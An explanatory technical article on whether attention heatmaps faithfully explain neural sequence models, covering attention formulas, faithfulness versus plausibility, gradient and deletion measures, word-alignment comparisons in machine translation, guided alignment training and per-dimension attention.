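# Attention weights as explanations in neural sequence models: what one score per token hides and what finer scores show

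## How attention weights are computed and what it means for them to explain an output

Attention is a component of neural networks that process text and other sequences. For each piece of output, attention assigns every input token (a word or a fragment of a word) a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The network then uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the technique to machine translation. Attention has since become the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

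The weights are easy to extract and there is one for each word, so researchers often draw them as a heatmap, a grid in which darker cells mark larger weights. A reader who sees a dark cell over "dull" in a film review naturally concludes that the word moved the model towards a negative verdict. Researchers have disagreed about whether the heatmap supports that conclusion since Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that standard attention does not give meaningful explanations of predictions.

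### From a sentence to hidden states

A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time. Each token first becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At step t the network combines the vector xₜ of the current token with the vector it computed one step earlier:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The function f contains adjustable numbers, which training sets. Its result hₜ is the hidden state for token t.

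Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, from which a second network, the decoder, produced the translation. Quality fell on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept a hidden state for each token t. Their encoder uses two recurrent networks, one running from left to right and the other from right to left, and each produces 1,000 numbers per token. Together these form a hidden state of 2,000 numbers, which carries information about the whole sentence with a strong focus on the words around t.

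A heatmap labels its cells with words, but each weight multiplies a hidden state. In "a dull film", the hidden state for "film" also contains some information about "dull".

### Score, softmax, weighted sum

Attention takes as input the hidden states h₁, …, hₙ and a query vector q, which represents the current state of the computation. In translation, the query is the decoder's hidden state just before it produces the next word. In question answering, it can be a vector representing the question.

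The computation begins with an attention score eⱼ for each token, a raw number, positive or negative, that rates how well hⱼ matches q. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The network then computes the weighted sum c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ. The vector c is the only output of attention.

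Two score functions are in common use. The additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues is a small neural network, vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂q), with learned matrices W₁ and W₂ and a learned vector v. The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler dot-product score multiplies q and h coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) compared it with a version of the additive score and a third form that places a learned matrix between the two vectors.

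In an invented example, the input is "a dull film", each hidden state has two coordinates, and each token's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the query q = (0, 1).

| Token | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0.090, 0) |
| dull | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1.330) |
| film | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0.245, 0.245) |

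The last column adds up to the attention output, (0.335, 1.575).

With the same hidden states and query, the additive score with v = (1, 1) and matrices that leave vectors unchanged gives scores of 1.523, 0.995 and 1.726, and weights of 0.355, 0.210 and 0.435. "Dull" goes from the largest weight to the smallest. In a real model, training would choose the matrices, and the choice of scoring function then seems to matter less. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both kinds and found generally comparable results.

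Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every weight unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights therefore measure tokens relative to one another, and they sum to 1 even when no token is useful.

In every version described so far, one weight multiplies a token's whole vector. The 0.665 for "dull" multiplies both of its coordinates, 0 and 2, so "dull" supplies most of the second coordinate of the attention output and none of the first. The first coordinate gets 0.245 from "film" and 0.090 from "a". If the next layer relies on the first coordinate, the darkest cell of the heatmap marks a token that contributed nothing to that coordinate. Per-dimension attention, a later variant, computes a separate weight for each coordinate.

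### Queries, keys, values and heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation model built around attention alone, with no recurrent network. Each layer updates each token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens.

Three learned matrices turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, applies softmax, and forms the weighted sum of the values. In the recurrent model a single hidden state served both for matching and for supplying content; here the key does the matching and the value supplies the content. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

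Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small and training slows. In the example above, where d is 2, the division would flatten the weights to 0.140, 0.576 and 0.284. Language models add a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and its weight to zero, so that a prediction can draw only on the text before it.

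A Transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model has eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the eight results and multiplies them by another learned matrix to get a vector of the full length, 512. Within a head, one weight still multiplies a whole value vector, but a token now receives eight weights per layer. The six encoder layers yield 48 heatmaps for a single sentence. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model with 28 layers of 24 heads, yields 672.

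A residual connection adds the attention output to the vector x that entered the layer, and the layer then normalises the sum, giving LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)). Next, a feed-forward network with its own residual connection transforms each token's vector separately. The information a token already carries therefore reaches the next layer whatever the attention weights are. An attention heatmap shows neither this route nor what the feed-forward network changes.

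### Three claims that people draw from a heatmap

The most modest claim is about how the model distributed its attention weights. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weight of each source word for each translated word in shades of grey. Such a plot is correct by construction as a record of those weights.

People usually also want attention to show which input words mattered to the output. Bahdanau and colleagues read the plots this way, as showing which source positions were "considered more important when generating the target word". Bastings and Filippova (2020) say in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that researchers who use attention as explanation often have this goal, whether they state it or not. Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use attention for this purpose, because other methods exist to measure the relevance of inputs.

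An experiment on small language models suggests that a token's attention weight can differ from its importance to the output. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. The largest constant raised the average weight on these tokens by 16–24%. Performance did not change in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, it seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled. However, replacing prepositions in the text with a neutral token harmed OPT-1.3B's predictions more than replacing as many content tokens did, at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain and not through the attention they receive.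 This inference is probably too strong, because they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the lack of benefit was found at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, and the LLaMA results rest on two random seeds per model. The experiment does show that putting more weight on a useful kind of token need not improve the output.

A heatmap can also be evidence of how a model is organised internally. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the maps of their Transformer and reported that individual heads had clearly learned different tasks, many of them apparently related to the syntax and meaning of sentences. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the debate, distinguishes such global explanations of the model from local explanations of a single decision. It concludes that most of the dispute is about local explanations. Evidence for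 one kind does not carry over to the other. For example, a head might consistently link verbs to their objects without affecting whether the model classed a particular review as negative.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate heatmaps measures only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap.

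Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

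Attention maps from real models can mislead in a similar way. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others, who trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised any attention weight on words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used those words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who inspected the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

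Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as binary. Any explanation simplifies, so an input on which it is wrong can always be found. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Gradients and deletion

If human judgement cannot settle whether a heatmap is faithful, researchers must compare it with something computed from the model. Two measures of a word's importance usually serve this purpose, and Jain and Wallace used both.

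The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so it excludes any effect a word has on the output by changing the weights. Leave-one-out deletion removes the word, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes. For a classifier, this change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

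The example of "a dull film" shows that a token's importance depends on whether we measure what its vector contributes to the output or what its presence changes. Let the model's output y be the first coordinate of the attention output, 0.335. The vector for "dull" contributes nothing to y. But if "dull" is deleted and the other two hidden states stay the same, softmax divides all the weight between "a" and "film", and y rises to 1. Deleting "film" lowers y only to 0.119, and deleting "a" lowers it to 0.269. Deleting "dull" has the largest effect because it held two thirds of the weight, which would otherwise have gone to tokens that do contribute to y. The gradient taken at the hidden states also ranks "dull" first, because with the weights fixed, a small increase in its first coordinate raises y by 0.665 times as much.

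Each measure also has its own limitations. A gradient describes a function only near the current input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises f by about 0.993, nearly to its limit of 1, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat. The gradient there is about 0.034, which makes the input look nearly irrelevant. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 1 recovers the full 0.993, but requires choosing a starting point.

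Deletion makes a larger change and so avoids this problem, but it fails when words duplicate one another. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, either of which is enough to produce the full output. Setting one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero, so deletion and the gradient both rate each input as unimportant, although the output depends on having at least one of them. The same may happen with a review that calls a film "dull" and "boring".

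Deleting a word can also leave a text unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the model is then extrapolating, so a large change in its output may reflect the oddity of the input more than the importance of the deleted word. For reasons like these, Jain and Wallace warn against treating either measure as ground truth. Both measures also share a limitation with the heatmap. They score each word separately, but the effect of "not good" comes from the two words together.

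## Word alignment heatmaps in recurrent translation models

Machine translation researchers drew grids linking the words of two sentences long before attention existed. These grids record word alignments. A mark in a cell means that the target word in that row translates the source word in that column. Statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, relied on these alignments to build a table of phrases with their likely translations. Programs such as GIZA++, and later the simpler fast-align, estimated the alignments from large collections of translated sentences. Li (2022) explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* that alignment turned the task of translating a whole sentence into the easier task of translating its parts.

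When Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to neural translation, they presented it as a new way of aligning words. Li counts more than 20 uses of "alignment" in their paper and only three of "attention". They called the small network that computes the scores an alignment model, and they interpreted each weight as the probability that the target word is a translation of the source word. Under this interpretation, the attention output is the expected hidden state over all possible alignments.

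The training data contained no alignments. Training adjusted the scoring network together with the rest of the system, and only to make correct translations more probable. Translation improved considerably. On English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score rose from 17.82 without attention to 26.75 with it. (BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.)

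### The pictures of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues published four heatmaps, with the English source words along the horizontal axis and the French output along the vertical. Lighter cells mark larger weights. They chose one sentence themselves and drew the other three at random from test sentences that had 10 to 20 words and no unknown words.

Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because English and French largely share their word order. A memorable exception is the phrase "European Economic Area", which the network translated as "zone économique européenne". In the row for "zone", the bright cell is at "Area", two words past the diagonal. In the next two rows, it moves back one word at a time, to "Economic" and then "European". This reversal is much better evidence of alignment than the diagonal. The diagonal alone is weak evidence because a network that simply moved through the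 source sentence at a steady pace would also produce one.

Another heatmap shows "the man" translated as "l'homme". The French article can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun, so "the" alone does not determine it. In the row for "l'", both "the" and "man" have substantial weight. In the first paper on attention, Bahdanau and colleagues counted this as an advantage over a conventional alignment, which would link "l'" only to "the".

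Li points out that in the same picture, the weight linking "said" to the French full stop is nearly as large as the weight linking it to "dit", its actual translation, and calls this a spurious alignment. The English sentence ends in "the man said.", so the hidden state for "said" probably also contained information about the full stop beside it.

Readers took the weights for word alignments because the grid looked like an alignment grid, its inventors used the word "alignment", and the bright cells were mostly where a bilingual reader would put them. Engineers also used the weights to replace placeholders for numbers or unknown words in a translation, copying in the source word with the largest weight. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg (2019) shows a similar grid for "history is a great teacher" and its German translation, in which "is" has a high weight for "ist". Stahlberg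 finds this significant because the system was trained only to translate, but adds that it would be wrong to think of the grid as a soft version of a traditional word alignment.

The evidence in 2014 consisted of four pictures that agreed with their authors' intuition. Measuring the agreement required an independent set of alignments.

### Comparing attention with an alignment tool

Koehn and Knowles (2017) made this comparison in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They used recurrent translation models that the University of Edinburgh had built for three language pairs, in both directions, and ran fast-align on each source sentence and the model's own translation of it. They computed two scores for each translated word. The match score is 1 if fast-align linked the translated word to the source word with the largest attention weight, and 0 otherwise. The probability-mass score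 is the total attention weight on the source words that fast-align linked to the translated word. If fast-align links "house" to "Haus", and "Haus" has the largest attention weight, 0.6, the match score is 1 and the probability-mass score is 0.6.

Because the models worked on fragments of words and fast-align on whole words, Koehn and Knowles had to convert the attention weights to whole words before comparing them with fast-align's alignments. They summed the weights over each source word's fragments and averaged them over each translated word's fragments. They left out translated words for which fast-align found no counterpart.

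| Direction | Match | Probability mass |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In five of the six directions, the largest weight falls on the aligned word about three times in four, although more than a third of the total weight lies elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may come from fast-align's own errors. According to figures that Li collects, fast-align has an error rate of 27.0% on a standard German-English test set, compared with 18.7% for GIZA++, so even a perfect alignment would sometimes disagree with it.

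That cannot account for the German-to-English result. In Koehn and Knowles's printed example, every bright cell appears to be off by one position, so the weight for each English word falls on a neighbour of the German word it translates. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They call the result an outlier, but add that they had seen equally large divergences under other data conditions.

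### Why a position is not a word

The shifted map is less puzzling given that the weights multiply hidden states, and that the hidden states around a word also contain information about it.

In an invented example, an encoder reads a three-word sentence from left to right. Each hidden state is the code of the current word plus half of the previous hidden state (hₜ = xₜ + ½hₜ₋₁).

| Position | Code of the word | Hidden state |
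|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5, 1) |

Suppose the decoder's next step depends on whether word 2 was present, which the second coordinate records. The decoder can put all its weight on position 2 and obtain the value 1, or put it all on position 3, obtain 0.5, and double that in the next layer. It receives the same information about word 2 either way, but the heatmap's bright cell is at word 2 in the first case and at word 3 in the second. The training loss depends only on the translation, so it doesn't directly favor the first.

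Real hidden states have far more capacity than this, enough to represent a word and its neighbours separately. With an encoder that reads in both directions, like Bahdanau and colleagues' encoder, the heatmap could shift in either direction. A large weight on position 5 therefore means that the decoder drew heavily on the hidden state at position 5, but not necessarily for information about word 5.

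This account shows that a shifted map is possible without loss of quality, but it doesn't explain why the Edinburgh model shifted in one translation direction and not in the other five. German grammar is an unlikely cause, because another recurrent German-to-English system, described below, put 54% of its attention weight on the aligned words. The two systems differ in architecture and were evaluated against different reference alignments, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 16% and 54% is too large for the reference alone to explain. Which position a model attends to seems to depend on the particular network and how its training went.

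### Nouns and verbs

Ghader and Monz (2017) asked in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* whether attention is wrong when it departs from word alignment. They trained two German-to-English systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs. In the first, the decoder computes its attention weights without information about its earlier attention. In the second, called input-feeding, the decoder also receives the vector that combines its previous hidden state and attention output, so the weights for one word can depend on those for the previous word.

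As a reference they used 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. The usual measure of agreement is the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here A is the set of links to be judged, S the links the annotators considered sure, and P those they considered at least possible. A perfect alignment scores 0. Ghader and Monz took the source word with the largest weight as the aligned word and obtained an error rate of 0.60 for the simpler system and 0.37 for input-feeding, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++. Input-feeding also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 compared with 23.85 for the simpler system.

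Ghader and Monz divided the results by the part of speech of the English word being produced. They found that better alignment did not make for better translation for every kind of word, although the totals alone might suggest that it does.

| English word | Weight on aligned German words |
|---|---|
| Number | 73% |
| Noun | 68% |
| Adjective | 66% |
| Punctuation | 55% |
| Adverb | 50% |
| Conjunction | 50% |
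| Verb | 49% |
| Preposition | 47% |
| Determiner | 45% |
| Pronoun | 45% |
| Particle | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

The annotators linked a noun to 1.1 source words on average and a verb to 1.2, so the low figure for verbs is not due to their having many counterparts. It does not go with poor translation either. Ghader and Monz measured how much probability the input-feeding system gave to each correct English word, and it predicted verbs better than nouns, although its attention for verbs was about twice as far from the manual alignment. Attention close to the alignment tended to go with good predictions for nouns, but the correlation was low for verbs.

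Ghader and Monz also parsed the German sentences to find out which words received the attention weight that did not fall on the aligned word. For verbs, 16% of this weight fell on adverbs and negations, and 9% each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. A human translator would also consult these words. They conclude that translating verbs requires some weight on words other than the aligned one.

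Their evidence does not quite show that the weight on these words is necessary. They did not remove it to see whether the translation got worse, and a low correlation would also be expected if the stray weight made no difference. Verbs may instead be easy to predict because the model is given the correct preceding English words during the measurement, and these often narrow down the choice of verb. The weight on subjects is also small, at 9% of the 51% that misses the aligned words, or less than 5% of the total. Punctuation received 14% of the same remainder, more than subjects did, and it is hard to see what a comma contributes to the choice of a verb. The weight on a comma may reflect the use of information about the clause before it, which the hidden state at the comma also contained because the encoder in these systems read only from left to right.

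### A bad alignment can be a good explanation

Even so, Ghader and Monz's argument shows that it is a mistake to use alignment to judge heatmaps as explanations. An alignment records which words correspond in meaning, while an explanation of the output should record which words the model used to produce it. These can differ because a translator, human or artificial, often has to use words that do not correspond to the one being written.

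For example, the German verb "läuft" means "is running" in "der Hund läuft" (the dog is running) but "is on" in "der Film läuft" (the film is on). A person aligning the second sentence would link "is on" only to "läuft", and "film" to "Film". But a system that chose "is on" over "is running" must have used "Film", or a hidden state containing it, so a faithful explanation would include "Film". Koehn and Knowles also allow that a verb's subject and object may receive attention because they help to disambiguate the verb.

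The German-to-English map that was off by one position correctly records which hidden states the decoder combined, but a reader who takes the word labels at face value will believe that each English word came from a neighbour of its real source. Both this shift and the spread of weight around verbs lower the match score, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Telling them apart would require changing or deleting source words to see how the translation changes.

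Conversely, a heatmap can match the alignment and still explain little. The decoder also receives the words it has already produced, and after "ladies and" it needs hardly any support from the source sentence to predict "gentlemen". Li describes work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on a Transformer, where the preceding output contributed most to predictions of this kind. A heatmap over the source words does not show that contribution, and because its weights must sum to 1, the total attention it shows is the same for these predictions as for any other.

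### Training attention to follow an alignment

Engineers can train attention to align words if it does not do so reliably. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*. They were translating eBay product titles, which are full of brand names, model numbers and words the system had never seen. They replaced many of these with placeholders and used the attention weights to put the originals back, so a misplaced weight could restore the wrong one.

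They attributed part of the problem to the order of computation. The decoder computes its weights before it has produced the next word, using only its hidden state and the previous word. If the previous word is a placeholder, it does little to help find the right position. An alignment tool has an easier task because it works on two complete sentences.

Chen and colleagues first ran GIZA++ on the training sentences. This gave them a matrix A in which Aₜᵢ is the probability that target word t corresponds to source word i. They then added to the usual translation loss a penalty for attention weights αₜᵢ that differ from it:

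G = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ Aₜᵢ log αₜᵢ

where T is the number of target words. If GIZA++ links a target word to a single source word, the word's contribution to the sum is minus the logarithm of the weight on that source word. A weight of 0.49, the average that Ghader and Monz found for verbs, costs 0.71, and a weight of 0.9 costs only 0.11. The penalty disappears when the aligned word has all the weight. After training, the system translates without any help from GIZA++.

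On product titles the BLEU score rose from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the form and strength of the penalty. On TED talks translated from German to English, it rose only from 23.4 to 23.8, and the number of corrections the translations needed, a second measure, got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suspected that the system could learn to align ordinary sentences on its own. Ghader and Monz instead point to the kinds of words involved. Product titles consist largely of names and nouns, for which attention close to the alignment is useful, but ordinary sentences also contain verbs, for which the penalty takes weight away from other words that help. If so, guidance should make the translation of verbs worse, but neither group tested this. The harm might be slight, since the hidden state for a verb can already contain information about its subject.

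Guided training also changes what a heatmap can be evidence of. In the 2014 models, the match between bright cells and translated words was a discovery, because the models were not trained to produce it. In a guided model, it shows only that the penalty worked. The heatmap becomes more plausible to a bilingual reader and a better guide for copying product names, but its resemblance to an alignment is no longer evidence of which words the network needs. The gender-bias experiment of Pruthi and others, described in the previous section, used a penalty on attention weights for the opposite purpose, to hide words that the classifier still used.

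Guidance worked well for producing alignments, including in Transformers. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) reports that guidance lowered the German-English alignment error rate from 21.5% to 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for GIZA++.

### Word alignment without attention weights

Most recent aligners don't use attention weights to align words. Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) describe the alignments obtained from a translation model's attention as poor, and their aligner, *TransAlign*, uses only the model's encoder. It encodes the source sentence and its translation separately, producing one vector per token, and computes the dot product of every source vector with every target vector. Applying softmax along the rows and, separately, along the columns gives two normalised versions of the resulting grid. Two tokens count as aligned if their value exceeds a small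 threshold in both versions.

These vectors also contain information about the surrounding words, yet each one is usually most similar to the vector of its word's translation. Context in a hidden state therefore allows attention to fall on a neighbouring position, but it does not erase the identity of the word at that position. Comparing the vectors directly can still recover that identity.

Without any training specifically for alignment, TransAlign had the lowest error rate of three aligners on four of eight language pairs when all words were counted. When Ebing and colleagues left out words with little meaning of their own, such as articles, it had the lowest error rate on six pairs, and its error rate for English and German fell from 17.7% to 11.8%. Content words matter most when aligners are used to carry labels from one language to another, which Ebing and colleagues call the key remaining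 use of word aligners. For example, a system translates a Yoruba sentence into English, finds the names of people and places in the English version, and uses the alignment to mark them in the original. Across 28 languages, TransAlign averaged 78.3 on two labelling tasks of this kind, compared with 76.8 for the best competing aligner.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) extend the comparison of vectors to whole documents in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*. Names, conjunctions and punctuation marks recur many times in a long text, and a search over the full grid links unrelated occurrences. Their method, CTFAlign, first divides the grid into a few large blocks and keeps those in which the two texts are similar, along with some neighbouring blocks. It then repeats the search inside the kept blocks, doubling the resolution each time, until it reaches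 single tokens. Averaged over three models, this reduced the error rate from 0.412 to 0.326.

They also gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, one example and asked it to write out the alignments directly. On single sentences it was competitive for some language pairs, with error rates of 0.185 for English and French and 0.179 for Latin and Greek. On whole documents its error rate was above 0.93 for all six pairs.

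## Translation with a separate attention score for each dimension

The translation models described so far multiply each hidden state by a single weight, although a hidden state of 2,000 numbers carries information about a word, its neighbours and perhaps several possible meanings. In *Fine-Grained Attention Mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*, Choi, Cho and Bengio (2018) compute a separate weight for each of the 2,000 numbers, so the decoder can take some of them from one source word and the rest from another in a single step. They reported better translations. They also reported, on much weaker evidence, that single dimensions had taken on recognisable roles, such as marking articles or words about politics.

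### One softmax for each dimension

Before it produces a word, the decoder has its own hidden state z, the previous word of the translation y, and the hidden states h₁, …, hₙ of the source tokens. A conventional scoring network takes z, y and hⱼ and returns one number. The network of Choi and colleagues has as many outputs as hⱼ has dimensions:

eⱼᵈ = fᵈ(z, hⱼ, y)

eⱼᵈ is the score for dimension d of source token j, where the superscript d is an index, not a power. To get a score for each dimension from the additive score vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂q), we replace the vector v with a matrix that has one column per dimension.

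Softmax then runs over the tokens, separately within each dimension:

αⱼᵈ = exp(eⱼᵈ) / (exp(e₁ᵈ) + … + exp(eₙᵈ))

The attention output is an element-wise sum,

c = α₁ ⊙ h₁ + … + αₙ ⊙ hₙ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Dimension d of the output is therefore α₁ᵈh₁ᵈ + … + αₙᵈhₙᵈ, a weighted average of what the tokens hold in that dimension and nothing else.

Within each dimension, the weights of all tokens sum to 1. A single token's weights across dimensions have no fixed sum, so a token can have a weight near 1 in all 2,000 dimensions or near 0 in all of them. If each token's score is the same in every dimension, the formulas reduce to per-token attention. For a sentence of 20 tokens, per-dimension attention has 38,000 independent weights at each decoder step, compared with 19 for per-token attention.

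### Outputs that one weight per token cannot reach

If two source tokens have the hidden states h₁ = (4, 0) and h₂ = (0, 6), and per-token attention gives the first a weight of a, the second gets 1 − a and the output is (4a, 6 − 6a). As a goes from 0 to 1, the output moves along the straight line from (0, 6) to (4, 0), so it never reaches (4, 6). Getting the full 4 from the first token requires a = 1, which gives the second token a weight of 0 and removes its 6 from the output.

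With a separate weight for each dimension, the decoder can take its first coordinate from h₁ and its second from h₂. The output can then get arbitrarily close to (4, 6), but can't reach it because softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1. A score difference of 5 in each dimension gives (3.97, 5.96). The reachable outputs now fill the rectangle between (0, 0) and (4, 6). With more tokens and dimensions, the rectangle becomes a box that extends in each dimension from the smallest to the largest value among the tokens.

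Max pooling, an older technique that keeps the largest value in each dimension, also returns the corner (4, 6). Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018) point out in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* that per-dimension attention includes max pooling, plain averaging and per-token attention as special cases.

In this example, per-dimension weights add little. Equal per-token weights give (2, 3), which the next layer could double to (4, 6), because each token has a zero in the coordinate the other supplies. With h₁ = (4, 1) and h₂ = (2, 6), equal weights give (3, 3.5), and the next layer cannot recover the 4 from the 3, because 5 and 1 also average to 3. Per-dimension weights avoid this problem by not mixing the wanted number in each coordinate with the unwanted one.

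A heatmap needs one number for each pair of words, and here there are 2,000. The obvious remedy is to average over the dimensions, which is what Choi and colleagues did for one of their pictures. In the example with h₁ = (4, 0) and h₂ = (0, 6), the average conceals the difference between very different outputs:

| Weights in dimension 1 | Weights in dimension 2 | Output | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
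| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | (4, 6) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the last row, each token has half the averaged weight but contributes nothing, because its weight falls entirely on the coordinate where it is zero. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (4, 6) would give the same heatmap. A reader who sees two equally shaded cells can't tell whether the decoder blended the two words, took the nonzero coordinate of each in full, or got nothing from either.

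### English to German and English to Finnish

Choi and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 2 million for English to Finnish. They split the sentences into word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000.

They started from the 2014 model, with a different type of recurrent network, and changed its attention in two steps. They first gave the scoring network the previous word of the translation as an additional input, which produced a model they call AttY. They then changed the scoring network to return one score per dimension. AttY is therefore the right baseline for the per-dimension scores. Compared with the original model, the final model gains 2.92 BLEU for English to German with the simplest search, but more than half of that gain comes from the additional input.

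They also ran the comparison with what they call contextualization, a technique from an earlier paper. It multiplies each dimension of a word's input vector by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the whole sentence, so it can switch off dimensions before the encoder processes the word.

The table gives BLEU scores on the test sets. The beam width is the number of partial translations that the search keeps at each step. At width 1 the system takes the most probable next word each time, while at width 12 it can recover when that word leads to a less probable translation overall.

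| Translation into | Beam width | One score per token (AttY) | One score per dimension | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 19.15 | 20.49 | 1.34 |
| German | 12 | 21.41 | 22.50 | 1.09 |
| German, contextualized | 1 | 20.96 | 22.37 | 1.41 |
| German, contextualized | 12 | 23.25 | 23.74 | 0.49 |
| Finnish | 1 | 7.38 | 8.33 | 0.95 |
| Finnish | 12 | 8.91 | 9.32 | 0.41 |
| Finnish, contextualized | 1 | 8.67 | 9.02 | 0.35 |
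| Finnish, contextualized | 12 | 10.01 | 10.20 | 0.19 |

The reported gain of "up to +1.4 BLEU" comes from a beam width of 1. At width 12, which gives the best translations, the gain is between 0.2 and 1.1. A wider search seems to correct some of the mistakes that finer attention would prevent.

The size of the gain is uncertain. On the validation sets, which were used to decide when to stop training, the gain for German at width 12 is 0.23 without contextualization and 0.78 with it, whereas on the test set the gain is larger without contextualization. For contextualized Finnish, the gain is 0.95 on the validation set and 0.19 on the test set. All sixteen comparisons favour per-dimension attention, so it probably does improve scores, but they involve only four pairs of models, and Choi and colleagues report one score for each model without repeated training runs.

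Scoring each dimension separately makes the model about 3.5% larger, mostly because the last layer of the scoring network now has 2,000 outputs. Translating the German test set of 2,169 sentences took 2,902 seconds instead of 2,546, or 14% longer, and translation took 5% to 10% longer in the other three comparisons. Choi and colleagues did not enlarge the baseline by 3.5% in some other way, so a small part of the gain could come from the additional parameters.

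### Six dimensions of one sentence

The idea behind the method was that a word's vector holds several meanings at once and that the decoder should be able to pick one. The support for this comes from *Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation*, in which Choi, Cho and Bengio (2016) examined the vectors of "notebook" and "power". They collected each word's neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those vectors varied most. The neighbours of "notebook" were words like "diary" and "sketchbook" along one direction, and "laptop" and "palmtop" along another. The neighbours of "power" included "authority" along one direction and "microwatts" along the other.

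Each of these directions combines many dimensions of the vector, and the analysis computes them separately for every word. Contextualization and per-dimension attention both act on single dimensions, so they can cleanly separate the two meanings of "notebook" only if training has put those meanings into different dimensions. Choi and colleagues expected this to happen because training adjusts the vectors together with the part of the network that selects dimensions. They conceded that the assumption was "not easily verifiable" and relied on the improvement in translation instead. The later paper cites this work as having shown that each dimension of a word's vector could have a different meaning, but the analysis of "notebook" and "power" did not establish that.

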